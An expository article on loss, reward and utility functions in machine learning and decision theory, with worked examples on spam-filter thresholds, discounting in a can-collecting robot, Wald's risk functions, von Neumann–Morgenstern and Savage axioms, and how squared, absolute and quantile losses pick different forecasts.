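# Cost functions and utility functions in machine learning: what justifies them and how they differ from what people value

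## What are cost, loss, reward and utility functions?

Machine learning means building computer programs whose behaviour comes from data or experience instead of rules written by a programmer. Such a program contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure changes step by step. The procedure uses an objective function to measure whether a change made the program better or worse. An objective function is any function whose value an optimisation procedure raises or lowers. Cost, loss, reward and utility functions can all serve as objective functions. Statisticians usually speak of loss, control engineers of cost, researchers who train programs by trial and error of reward, and economists and philosophers of utility.

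Writers use these terms inconsistently. Raschka, in *What is the difference between a cost function and a loss function*, treats "cost" and "loss" as synonyms and "objective function" as the wider term, which also covers quantities to be maximised. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues note in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* that practitioners usually define objectives so that lower is better, but only by convention. Of these terms, only "utility" involves a claim about what some person prefers.

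### Filing one email

A loss function takes two inputs, the true state of the world and the decision taken, and returns a penalty. Nikulin's encyclopedia entry *Loss function* defines it as any non-negative function L(θ, d), where θ is the true state and d is the decision. An email is either spam or not, and a spam filter either blocks it or delivers it, so four numbers define the loss function for one email.

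| Action | Penalty if the email is spam | Penalty if it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Move it to the spam folder | 0 | 9 |
| Leave it in the inbox | 1 | 0 |

Correct decisions cost nothing. Hiding a legitimate email counts as nine times as bad as letting a spam message through.

The filter has no access to the truth and works from a probability. Suppose that it puts the chance of spam at 80%. The expected loss of an action is the sum of its penalties, each multiplied by the probability that it falls due:

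- Spam folder: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 9 = 1.8
- Inbox: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Statisticians call the expected loss the risk. The inbox has the lower risk, so the filter should leave the message there even though it is probably spam. If a message has probability p of being spam, the risk is 9(1 − p) for the folder and p for the inbox, so the folder has the lower risk only when p exceeds 0.9. In general, if hiding a legitimate email is λ times as bad as missing a spam message, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ).

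λ depends on what happens to a message after the filter has acted, so no amount of email can determine it. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, set λ at 999 for a filter that deletes what it blocks, which gives a threshold of 0.999. They set it at 9 for a filter that returns the message and asks the sender to try a private address, because the sender then has to do some work. *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail* sets λ at 1 for a program that only flags messages as possible spam, which gives a threshold of 0.5.

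Moving a message to a spam folder is somewhere between deleting it and flagging it, depending on how often the owner checks the folder. *"In vivo" spam filtering* reports an argument by Ken Schneider, the technology chief of a mail-filtering company, that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of the filter, because users then start checking the folder. If he is right, the first legitimate message blocked does more damage than the tenth, and a table with one fixed penalty per message cannot represent that difference.

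Flipping the sign of every entry turns the table of losses into a table of gains: 0 and −9 for the folder, −1 and 0 for the inbox. The expected gains are −1.8 for the folder and −0.8 for the inbox. The filter now picks the higher number, so the email still stays in the inbox. Adding the same amount to all four entries doesn't change the decision either. With 9 added to each, the expected gains become 7.2 and 8.2, and the inbox still leads by 1. Multiplying every entry by a positive number also preserves the decision, so Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, scale the two penalties to sum to 1. The 9 and the 1 then become 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.9 is also the threshold. This threshold is the best one for a filter whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the messages it rates at 80% really are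 spam.

### Three roles for one formula

A table like this can represent someone's preferences. Flipping its sign then gives a utility function, which is a function whose expected value ranks uncertain prospects in the order that person prefers them. Under the table above, a spam message in the inbox has a loss of 1. A gamble with a one in nine chance of hiding a legitimate email, and otherwise no error, also has an expected loss of 1. If the table represents the user's preferences, the user must be indifferent between the two. Someone who would accept the spam to avoid the gamble has a different utility function, or possibly none. A person's preference relation is their ranking of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, as better, worse or equally good. A utility function for it exists only if the relation meets certain axioms.

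The same formula can serve as a training target, where the requirements are mostly practical. Zhang and colleagues describe gradient descent, the basis of most training in deep learning. Each step calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. A count of misfiled emails is a poor target for this method because a tiny change in one parameter usually alters no decision, so the count doesn't change and gives no indication of which way to move the parameter.

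Practitioners therefore train on a surrogate loss, which is easier to optimise than the loss they care about. A common choice is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the filter gave to the correct label. If a message is spam and the filter raises its estimated probability of spam from 0.6 to 0.8, the log loss falls from 0.51 to 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter makes the same decision in both cases, so the owner of the inbox would notice no difference and need not care about log loss.

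Researchers also use such formulas to compare finished systems, and call them evaluation metrics. A metric can be a plain count, since no procedure has to follow its slope. A familiar example is accuracy, the share of cases that a system gets right. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, with a share above 50%. Fewer than 5% of papers used log loss for evaluation, although it is a standard loss for training. The classification will contain some errors, but they would have to be large to close that gap.

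Accuracy also has penalties built into it, because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. For the spam filter, that means a λ of 1. This choice can matter a lot. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested their filter on 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam. With a threshold of 0.999, one version caught about 74% of the spam, and 99.4% of the messages it blocked were spam, which works out to about 126 missed spam messages and 2 blocked legitimate ones. The filter's accuracy is roughly 95.6%, against 83.4% with no filter, so by this measure it looks like a clear improvement.

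At the researchers' assumed penalty of 999 for deleted mail, however, the two blocked messages cost 1,998 and the missed spam another 126, for a total of 2,124. Having no filter costs 481. At a penalty of 9, the same errors would cost 144, and the filter would be well worth having. Androutsopoulos and colleagues note that at a penalty of 999, even one blocked message made the filter worse than none. They concluded that it was unsafe for a system that deletes what it blocks.

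One formula can fill more than one of these roles. Flores and colleagues argue that log loss should be used more widely to evaluate models, because it averages performance over many possible penalty ratios, which suits cases where the right ratio isn't known in advance. But a formula's success in one role is no evidence that it suits another, and a loss that makes training run smoothly may reflect little of what anyone prefers.

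### Loss on past data and loss on new cases

Training can measure the loss only on messages that someone has already labelled. The average loss over those messages is the empirical risk. For n messages x₁ to xₙ with true labels y₁ to yₙ, and a filter f, it is

(1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))].

The filter's owner cares about the risk, which is the expected loss over the population of messages the filter might receive. The risk can be very different from the empirical risk. A program that only stored every training message with its label would have an empirical risk of zero but no basis for judging a new email.

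*Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook by Zhang and colleagues, illustrates a milder case with a single adjustable parameter. In its invented example, the empirical risk is lowest when the parameter is near 1.0, where it is about −1.2. (A real loss would be non-negative, but only the shape of the curve matters here.) The true risk is about −1.0 at that point and reaches its minimum of about −1.05 near 1.1. Minimising the empirical risk perfectly therefore gives the wrong parameter value, and the empirical risk at that value understates the true risk.

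Machine learning researchers call a large gap of this kind overfitting. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a student who memorises the practice questions and then fails the examination. To check for overfitting, researchers usually keep some of the labelled data out of training and measure the loss on this test set afterwards. This gives a fair estimate of the risk as long as future messages resemble the ones in the test set.

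A test set cannot show whether the penalties are right. If the owner's true ratio is 999 but the table uses 9, a filter can score very well on new messages by the table's penalties and still lose mail that the owner badly wanted to keep. The designer, meaning the person or organisation whose wishes the objective should express, can reduce overfitting by collecting more emails, but this does not reduce an error in the table.

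### Decisions in sequence

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with problems in which each action changes the situation the system must act in next. Controlling a robot and playing a game are such problems. Sorting email mostly isn't, because filing one email has little effect on which emails arrive next. The system, called the agent, acts by trial and error and receives a number, the reward, at each step.

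*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action in the current one;
- a reward function, which assigns a number to each such step;
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which later rewards shrink.

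A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, often discounted. For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on it is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Take a robot that collects empty cans and receives a reward of 1 for each. It starts with a low battery and has three steps. If it searches at once, it finds three cans and the battery dies. If it recharges first, it finds nothing on the first step and three cans on each of the next two.

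| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Recharge when the battery is low | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 + 2.43 = 5.13 | 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 |

At a discount factor of 0.9 the robot should recharge, although recharging brings no reward. At 0.5 it should run its battery flat. The best choice changes at about 0.62, where γ + γ² equals 1. Only the discount factor differs between these cases, so it is as much a part of the objective as the reward for a can, and someone has to choose it. When chance affects what happens, the agent maximises the expected return, just as the spam filter minimised its expected loss. The sign convention carries over too, so an engineer who assigns a cost of −1 to each can and minimises the total will get the same behaviour.

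In this example, the agent is separate from the person who wants the cans. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on when rewards can express goals, covers this case. A designer has the preferences and sends the learning agent a signal that reflects them. The designer can supply the rewards and discounts separately, or supply rewards that are already discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, the recharging robot's discounted rewards would be 0, 2.7 and 2.43. Either way, only the numbers the agent receives affect its training, not anything else the designer wanted.

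### Three questions about the number

The 9 in the spam table might be a rough guess, or it might record a trade-off the user would accept. The expected losses are the same either way, so calculating them can't show which it is. The number counts as a utility only if some actual person's preferences support it.

A reward function can differ from what its designer values. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this possibility with two reward functions. One represents the designer's preferences. The agent optimises the other, a proxy that only approximates the first because the preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly. If the designer wanted a tidy office, one point per can is such a proxy.

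Theories of optimal agents need such a function because it is part of what they mean by "optimal". The robot's best policy changed when the discount factor did, and without a reward and a discount factor, no policy in the table would have been best. This doesn't settle whether a capable agent must itself have a utility function, or whether people merely find one convenient for describing what the agent does.

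## Why should a statistician's loss count as a utility?

Penalties for errors came into mathematics from astronomy, where observers had to combine several imperfect measurements of the same quantity. Pierre-Simon Laplace measured the loss from an error by its absolute value, so an error of 2 gives a loss of 2 whether the estimate is too high or too low. Carl Friedrich Gauss used the square, so the same error gives a loss of 4.

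Gauss wrote that how much loss to assign to each error is partly a matter of our own discretion. Neyman (1956) quotes the passage in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*. Gauss compared taking a measurement to a game of chance in which the player can only lose. Every possible error brings a loss, and the risk of the game is the expected loss. The error itself can't be the loss, because errors in one direction would then count as gains, so the loss has to be a function that is always positive. Infinitely many functions meet that condition, and Gauss chose the square because it is the simplest.

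Gauss said that Laplace's convention, absolute error, was "no less arbitrary than mine", in the English translation that the statistician Stephen Portnoy quotes in *The shock of the mean* (Significance, 2018). Gauss asked whether one error of double size is as tolerable as a single error made twice, or worse. Under absolute error the two are equally bad, since 2 = 1 + 1. Under squared error, the double error is twice as bad, since it counts as 4 and the two single errors count as 1 + 1. Gauss thought no mathematical proof could settle the matter.

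Gauss did have a practical argument for squared error, which is that it leads to simple and general results while absolute error is hard to analyze. Portnoy is unconvinced, because absolute error is in the same units as the measurement, which he considers more natural, and linear programming has since made it easy to compute with. *The Method of Least Squares*, an annotated guide to the original papers, records that critics also accused Gauss of begging the question, because his 1823 argument assumes that the importance of an error grows with its square. Gauss presented that assumption as a convention, so the criticism would be serious only if he had been trying to prove that squared error is the right loss. The convenience of squared error, like that of a surrogate loss, is not evidence of what anyone prefers.

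### Comparing rules when the truth is unknown

Abraham Wald, who worked in statistics from about 1937 until he died in an aeroplane accident in 1950, built a general theory of decisions on expected loss. Kasy (2026), in *Statistical decision theory*, sets out its parts. There is an unknown state of the world θ, and there are data X whose probabilities depend on θ. A decision rule δ turns the data into an action, and the loss L depends on that action and on θ. The risk function gives the expected loss of a rule separately for each possible state:

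R(δ, θ) = E_θ[L(δ(X), θ)].

Suppose an instrument gives one reading X of a quantity μ, with random noise of variance 1, and we estimate μ by multiplying X by a fixed number β. Under squared-error loss, the risk of this estimate is β² + (β − 1)²μ². The first term comes from the noise and the second from the systematic error that the multiplication introduces.

| Rule | Risk if μ = 0 | Risk if μ = 1 | Risk if μ = 3 |
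|---|---|---|---|
| Report the reading (β = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Report half the reading (β = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Always report 0 (β = 0) | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Report double the reading (β = 2) | 4 | 5 | 13 |

Doubling the reading is worse than reporting it, whatever μ is, so statisticians call doubling inadmissible. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Admissibility is a weak requirement. Always reporting 0 ignores the data but is admissible, because no other rule can match its risk of zero when μ is 0. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, proves that no rule has the lowest risk in every state, except in the trivial case where the data reveal the answer with certainty.

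Choosing among admissible rules therefore requires a further principle. One option is to weight each state by a prior probability and pick the rule with the lowest weighted average risk, which is called the Bayes rule for that prior. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², the Bayes rule in the example multiplies the reading by τ²/(1 + τ²), which halves it when τ² = 1. As τ² grows, the multiplier approaches 1, so reporting the reading unchanged is a limit of Bayes rules. Another option is to pick the rule whose highest risk in any state is lowest, which is called the minimax rule. Among the four rules in the table, the minimax rule is to report the reading unchanged, because its risk is 1 in every state and each of the others has a risk above 1 in some state.

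Bayes rules turn out to cover nearly everything worth considering. Kasy gives a simple version of this result, the complete class theorem, with three conditions:

- the set of possible states is compact, for example all values from 0 to 10 with both ends included;
- the set of achievable risk functions is convex, which statisticians can ensure by allowing rules that choose at random between other rules;
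- the risk of every rule varies continuously with the state.

Every admissible rule is then the Bayes rule for some prior. In more general settings, such as the instrument example, where μ can be any number, some admissible rules may be limits of Bayes rules rather than Bayes rules themselves.

A diagram for two states shows why. Each rule is a point, with its risk in one state on the horizontal axis and its risk in the other on the vertical axis. The admissible rules lie on the lower left edge of the region these points form. Because the region is convex, a straight line can touch the edge at any of these points without cutting into the region, and the line's slope gives the two prior weights.

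The theorem takes the loss function as given, so it gives no reason to prefer Laplace's loss to Gauss's. It also doesn't separate the weights from the losses, because the weighted risk depends only on their product. In the spam example, an 80% chance of spam and a penalty of 9 for hiding a legitimate email gave expected losses of 1.8 for the folder and 0.8 for the inbox. A filter with equal penalties of 1 would have expected losses in the same ratio if it put the chance of a legitimate email at 1.8/2.6, or about 69%. A filter's decisions alone therefore can't show whether it assigns a high penalty to hiding legitimate email or a high probability to an email being legitimate.

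Wald's theory also relies on mean loss, and that choice needs a justification. Evans puts "arbitrary?" in brackets beside it and points out that one could use the median instead. The gamble with a one in nine chance of hiding a legitimate email has a mean loss of 1 but a median loss of 0, so a user who judged by medians would consider it as good as perfect filtering.

### From preferences to numbers

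The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a justification in 1944. They started with a preference relation over gambles and derived numerical utilities from it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* lists their four axioms. In the table below, A, B and C are any outcomes or gambles, A ≽ B means a person considers A at least as good as B, and A ~ B means the person is indifferent between them. The expression pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

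| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two options. Indifference is allowed, but having no view is not. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in circles. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of the same third option does not change which is better. | For 0 < p < 1: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C |
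| Continuity | For an option between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |

A preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the utility of a gamble is the expected utility of its outcomes, and A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B).

The email example shows where the numbers come from. Let A be an email filed correctly, B a spam message in the inbox and C a legitimate email hidden in the spam folder. The user likes A best and C least, so set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Continuity guarantees that some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. To find it, vary the probability until the user has no preference. If this happens at an 80% chance of A, otherwise C, then

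u(B) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

Independence lets us use this number in other gambles. Suppose the user faces an even chance of B or C. Since B is as good as an 80% chance of A and otherwise C, we can replace B with that gamble. The user then has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of A and otherwise gets C, so the gamble's utility is 0.4. The expected utility of the original gamble is also 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. Any gamble over the three outcomes reduces in this way to some chance of the best one, and a higher chance is better. The mean, rather than the median, is therefore the right summary for a person whose preferences obey the axioms.

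The same answer shows that the spam table doesn't match this user's preferences. Relative to correct filing, the user loses 0.2 from a spam message in the inbox and 1 from a hidden legitimate email, a ratio of five, but the table has a ratio of nine. To match the table, the user would have had to name 8/9, or about 89%, instead of 80%. At a ratio of five, the filter should move a message to the spam folder once the chance of spam exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. Under the table, a message with an 85% chance of being spam would stay in the inbox, although the user would rather have it in the folder.

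Experiments have found that people break the axioms, and independence in particular has long been doubted. Kasy says he finds independence debatable and the complete class theorem more convincing. That theorem is a good reason to use prior weights, but it compares rules by their expected loss, so it already assumes that the mean is the right way to summarise a gamble over losses. Someone who rejects independence for gambles over outcomes still needs a reason to use the mean.

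### Scale, zero point and regret

The values 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes were arbitrary. With u(A) = 100 and u(C) = 20, the same indifference would give u(B) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. Every new number is 80 times the old one plus 20. By the theorem, if u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ in the size of a degree and the position of zero. So it makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another. Ratios of differences are meaningful, however, because they are the same on every such scale. The step from B up to A is a fifth of the step from C up to A, whether utilities run from 0 to 1 or from 20 to 100.

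A transformation that keeps the outcomes in order can still change how gambles compare with them. Squaring the original numbers leaves A at 1 and C at 0 but moves B to 0.64. The gamble with an 80% chance of A still has an expected value of 0.8, so it would now rank above B, even though the user said that the two were equally good.

When the person's action has no influence on which state is true, one more change leaves the decisions intact. Take two actions, a and b, with these losses:

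| Action | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Regret is the loss minus the smallest loss available in that state. In state 2, a loses 10 and b loses 9, so the regret from a is 1. If state 1 has probability q, the expected loss is 10(1 − q) for a and 8q + 9(1 − q) for b, a difference of 1 − 9q. The expected regret is 1 − q for a and 8q for b, which gives the same difference. So a is better by both measures whenever q is above 1/9. The measures must agree because converting to regret subtracts the same amount, 9(1 − q), from every action's expected loss.

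Converting losses to regrets changes the minimax choice. The worst loss is 10 for a and 9 for b, so a minimax decision maker who uses losses picks b. The worst regret is 1 for a and 8 for b, so one who uses regrets picks a. A person who refuses to assign probabilities to the states therefore has to specify the zero point of the loss in each state.

An action's regret also depends on which other actions are available. If we add an action c with losses of 20 and 0, the smallest loss in state 2 becomes 0, and the regrets become (0, 10) for a, (8, 9) for b and (20, 0) for c. The worst regrets are then 10, 9 and 20, so the minimax regret choice goes back to b. Adding c has reversed the choice between a and b, even though c itself isn't chosen. Minimizing expected loss can't cause such a reversal, because the expected losses of a and b don't depend on c.

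Many statistical loss functions are already regrets. Evans defines a loss as zero exactly when the answer is right, and the spam table likewise assigns 0 to both blocking spam and delivering legitimate mail. These two zeros don't mean that the outcomes are equally good. A user might be much happier to receive a letter from a friend than to be spared an advertisement, and the table can still produce the right filing decisions for that user.

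### Savage's probabilities and small worlds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles have known probabilities, like bets on a fair coin, but most decisions don't. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to subjective probabilities, which express a person's own degrees of belief (Naudé, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*). He derived probability and utility together from a single set of preferences.

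Savage's preferences are over acts. An act assigns a consequence to each state of the world, just as each row of the spam table does. If a user can bet either that the next email is spam or that it is legitimate, for the same prize, and prefers to bet on spam, then the user considers spam more likely. Comparing such bets with bets on events that the user has divided into many equally likely parts gives a numerical probability. Given these probabilities, the utilities follow from gambles as before. One of the seven axioms Evans counts in Savage's system is the sure-thing principle, which plays the part of independence. Under this principle, states in which two acts have the same consequence should not affect the choice between them.

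We can infer the user's beliefs from the bets only if the prize is worth the same to the user in both states. If the user considers spam and legitimate mail equally likely but values the prize twice as much when the message is spam, they will bet like someone who gives spam a probability of 2/3 and values the prize equally in both cases. The complete class theorem leaves this same ambiguity between weights and penalties. Savage removed it by assuming that the value of a consequence doesn't depend on the state.

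In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) also presented statistics based on personal probability as a natural late development of earlier work on tests and admissible rules, though he acknowledged that this view was controversial.

He restricted the theory to what he called small worlds, which are simplified descriptions of a decision with a manageable list of states and consequences. The spam table is a very small world. It has two states, and it treats "legitimate email hidden" as a single consequence, although the hidden email could be a newsletter or a job offer. In a larger world this consequence is itself a gamble, and its penalty of 9 is an average over everything that might follow. If the user starts looking for work, the share of important emails rises and the average changes, even though the user's preferences about newsletters and job offers haven't changed. A utility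 that is correct for a small world can therefore become wrong when something the description leaves out changes.

Naudé argues from this restriction that AI systems built on expected utility belong in narrow applications, where the possible outcomes can be listed. The restriction is a good reason to doubt a utility function outside the setting it came from, but it doesn't prove that such a system will fail there, because a small world can approximate a larger one well enough.

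### Is a scientific inference a decision?

Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistical testing, rejected this approach for scientific research. Error Statistics' *R.A. Fisher* (2018) reprints the summary of his 1955 paper, in which he wrote that the attempt to turn significance tests into "decisions" in Wald's sense came from several misapprehensions. According to Neyman, one of his main targets, Fisher mainly complained that his opponents confused ordinary research with industrial acceptance sampling.

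In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a few items from a truckload and then accepts or rejects the whole load. A statistics textbook from Macmillan explains why a loss function suits this case. Rejecting a good load hurts the producer, accepting a bad one hurts the consumer, and both can find out how much money the error costs. A physicist who wrongly reports a new particle has no comparable way to put a monetary cost on the error.

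The textbook also gives the decision theorists' reply that the same economic thinking applies to every problem of inference, because researchers make decisions too. Neyman took an example from the work of Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates, who designed field trials that tested several fertilisers at once and checked whether the effect of one depended on the presence of another. If the test for such an interaction was not significant, they advised researchers to analyse the trial as though no interaction existed. Neyman asked whether this was "inductive reasoning" or a decision to take a certain action. He had shown in 1935 that with only three repetitions of each treatment, the procedure could give entirely misleading results far more often than the significance level suggested.

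The example shows that researchers act on their tests and need to know how often those actions go wrong, but it doesn't supply a loss function. Neyman's calculation required the probability of missing an interaction, but not a measure of how bad missing one would be. He also pointed out that the idea of assigning a loss to faulty judgements came from Laplace and Gauss, not from industry. He was right about the history, but Gauss had conceded that nothing in the problem determined the loss.

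John Tukey, another leading statistician, made a more careful version of the objection in a 1955 dinner talk, published in 1960 and summarised in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (Lakens, 2022). For Tukey, a decision is a choice to act for the present as if something were true. The same person can sensibly buy a train ticket for a holiday in three months and take out life insurance in case of death tomorrow. A conclusion is a statement that scientists accept until unusually strong evidence goes against it. They reach it without regard to its consequences, and it becomes part of a body of knowledge on which others build.

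Tukey's reason for keeping conclusions was largely sociological. Scientists can no longer meet in one room to agree on what to do, so they need to send each other conclusions. This makes it hard to assign a loss to a published result, because its readers may face different losses, which the researcher doesn't know. For example, a report that a fertiliser works may reach both a farmer who risks one season's income and a government considering a national subsidy.

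The line between conclusions and decisions is hard to draw in practice. Lakens, who finds the distinction useful, admits that researchers often have to build on findings that nobody has firmly established, and must decide which are worth the risk. Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We’re Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, found the two categories clear enough as descriptions but could not tell them apart as methods. Rice (2010), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formulation of Fisher’s Approach to Testing*, goes further and treats Fisher's own style of testing as a decision between reporting a finding and giving no firm conclusion.

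Rice's result suggests that Fisher was wrong if he thought that decision theory could not describe his tests. But writing a test as a decision problem doesn't show that its loss function expresses what the scientist wants, so the objection still applies there. A spam filter is closer to the truckload case, because it has to act on every message and its owner can at least say how bad each mistake would be. A published accuracy figure is closer to a conclusion in Tukey's sense, since its readers will use the system for different purposes, and how bad a mistake is will depend on the purpose.

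### What the theorems establish about a given loss

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows only that if a person's preferences obey four axioms, some utility function represents them. Savage's theorem also gives a probability for each event. Neither theorem implies that squared error, or any other formula, is a particular person's utility function. The axioms also allow strange tastes. For example, a user who would rather lose legitimate mail than receive it can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

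Data on the outcomes can't show that a loss is someone's utility. Evans concludes that, in general, evidence doesn't seem able to prove a loss function wrong. He makes an exception for losses derived from the statistical model itself, because data can count against the model. The relevant evidence is about the person. A loss with its sign flipped counts as that person's utility only if it ranks gambles as the person does.

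Gauss's question about the double error can be answered from an astronomer's preferences between gambles. Gauss's squared error and Laplace's absolute error both rank errors by size, so preferences between errors that are sure to occur can't decide between them. Suppose the astronomer compares a sure error of 2 with a gamble that gives an error of 3 with probability p and otherwise no error. Under absolute error the two are equally bad when 3p = 2, which makes p about 67%. Under squared error they are equally bad when 9p = 4, which makes p about 44%. If the astronomer is indifferent at 50%, neither function is the right loss for that person, even if their preferences satisfy every axiom.

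## What does each common loss function commit its user to?

The loss function affects which answer is best, as well as how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a shop's last five deliveries took 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 days, and the shop must quote one delivery time to its next customer. If the next delivery is equally likely to take any of these five times, the best quote could be 2, 4 or 12 days, depending on the loss function.

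| Quote (days) | Total squared error | Total absolute error | Total cost if each day too low costs 9 and each day too high costs 1 | Number of wrong quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 12 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 87 | 13 | 85 | 4 |
| 4 | 82 | 16 | 80 | 5 |
| 12 | 402 | 40 | 40 | 4 |

Squared error is lowest at the mean, which is 4. Gutmann (2025) proves this in the lecture notes *Decision making under uncertainty* by splitting the expected squared error of a quote a into V + (m − a)². Here m is the mean and V is the variance, the average squared distance of the values from their mean. V does not depend on the quote, so the expected squared error is lowest when the other term is zero, at a = m. In the example V is 16.4, so a quote of 2 has an expected squared error of 16.4 + 4 = 20.4, a fifth of the 102 in the table.

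Absolute error is lowest at the median, which is 2. A small increase in the quote adds to the error for every delivery faster than the quote and reduces it by the same amount for every slower one, so the best quote has equal numbers on each side. If the slowest delivery had taken 102 days instead of 12, the median would still be 2, but the mean would have risen to 22.

Suppose quoting a day too low is nine times as bad as quoting a day too high, because customers resent a broken promise. Between 3 and 12 days, each extra day on the quote then adds 4 to the total loss, one for each of the four faster deliveries, and subtracts 9 for the slow one, so the best quote is 12 days. In general, if the loss is k₁ for each day too low and k₂ for each day too high, the best quote is the k₁/(k₁ + k₂) quantile. With k₁ = 9 and k₂ = 1, this is the 0.9 quantile, the smallest value that at least 90% of deliveries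 don't exceed. Statisticians call this asymmetric version of absolute error the quantile loss or pinball loss.

The last column of the table uses 0–1 loss, which is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It is lowest at the most common value, which here is also 2. Anyone who uses it treats a quote that is one day out as no better than one that is ten days out.

Deciding to report the mean doesn't settle which loss to use. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains that, under weak conditions, a loss is lowest at the mean exactly when it has the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and φ is a convex function. Squared error comes from φ(x) = x². Taking φ(x) = −log x gives a different loss, y/x − log(y/x) − 1, which in the example is also lowest at 4. But the two losses rank wrong quotes differently. Squared error is lower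 for a quote of 2 (102) than for a quote of 7 (127), while the other loss is lower for 7 (about 2.6) than for 2 (about 3.5).

### Forecasts made without a stated loss

People often ask for a "best" forecast and choose a measure of error later. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price to show what can go wrong. His "statistician" knows how the simulation generates the prices and forecasts each day's true mean. The "optimist" always forecasts 5 and the "pessimist" 0.05.

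| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute error divided by outcome | Mean absolute error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician wins only on squared error, although the other two forecasters ignore the data. She loses on absolute error because she forecasts the mean, while absolute error is lowest at the median, which is less than half the mean in this simulation. When Gneiting let her adapt each forecast to the loss, her absolute error fell to 0.86 and her error relative to the forecast fell to 0.75, the best scores in both columns.

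Dividing the error by the outcome favours low forecasts. A forecast close to zero can't be more than about 100% wrong, but a higher forecast can be wrong by any percentage if the price turns out to be tiny. In this simulation, the smallest possible forecast therefore scores best. Gneiting cites four surveys of businesses and other organisations, and in three of them between 44% and 52% of respondents used this measure. A firm that judges its sales forecasters this way may unknowingly encourage them to forecast too low.

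Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the loss in advance or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and using a loss whose expected value is lowest when they report that quantity. But he notes that no such loss exists for conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) points out that none exists for the variance alone either, although one does exist for the mean and variance together.

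### When to act on a probability

Many decisions are a choice between acting and not acting. Abbasnejad's *Decision-Theoretic Approximations for Machine Learning* gives the example of checking train wheels for cracks. A false alarm wastes one wheel, but a missed crack may cause a catastrophic accident.

The comparison of expected losses that gave the spam filter its threshold of 0.9 works here too. If p is the probability of a crack, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, the railway should replace the wheel when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which means when

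p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, so the railway should replace any wheel with more than a 5% chance of a crack. 0–1 loss treats the two errors as equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%.

When correct decisions also carry losses, F and M are the extra losses from making the wrong decision. Gutmann gives the example of a 70-year-old man who may have mild cognitive impairment and is considering four months of training sessions and a healthier lifestyle. If the man is impaired, he loses 0.0305 years of healthy life with the programme and 0.038 without it. If he isn't impaired, he loses 0.002 with the programme and nothing without it. So F is 0.002, M is 0.0075, and the threshold is about 21%. His probability of impairment is 11% before an online test and 67% after it, so he should start the programme only after the test.

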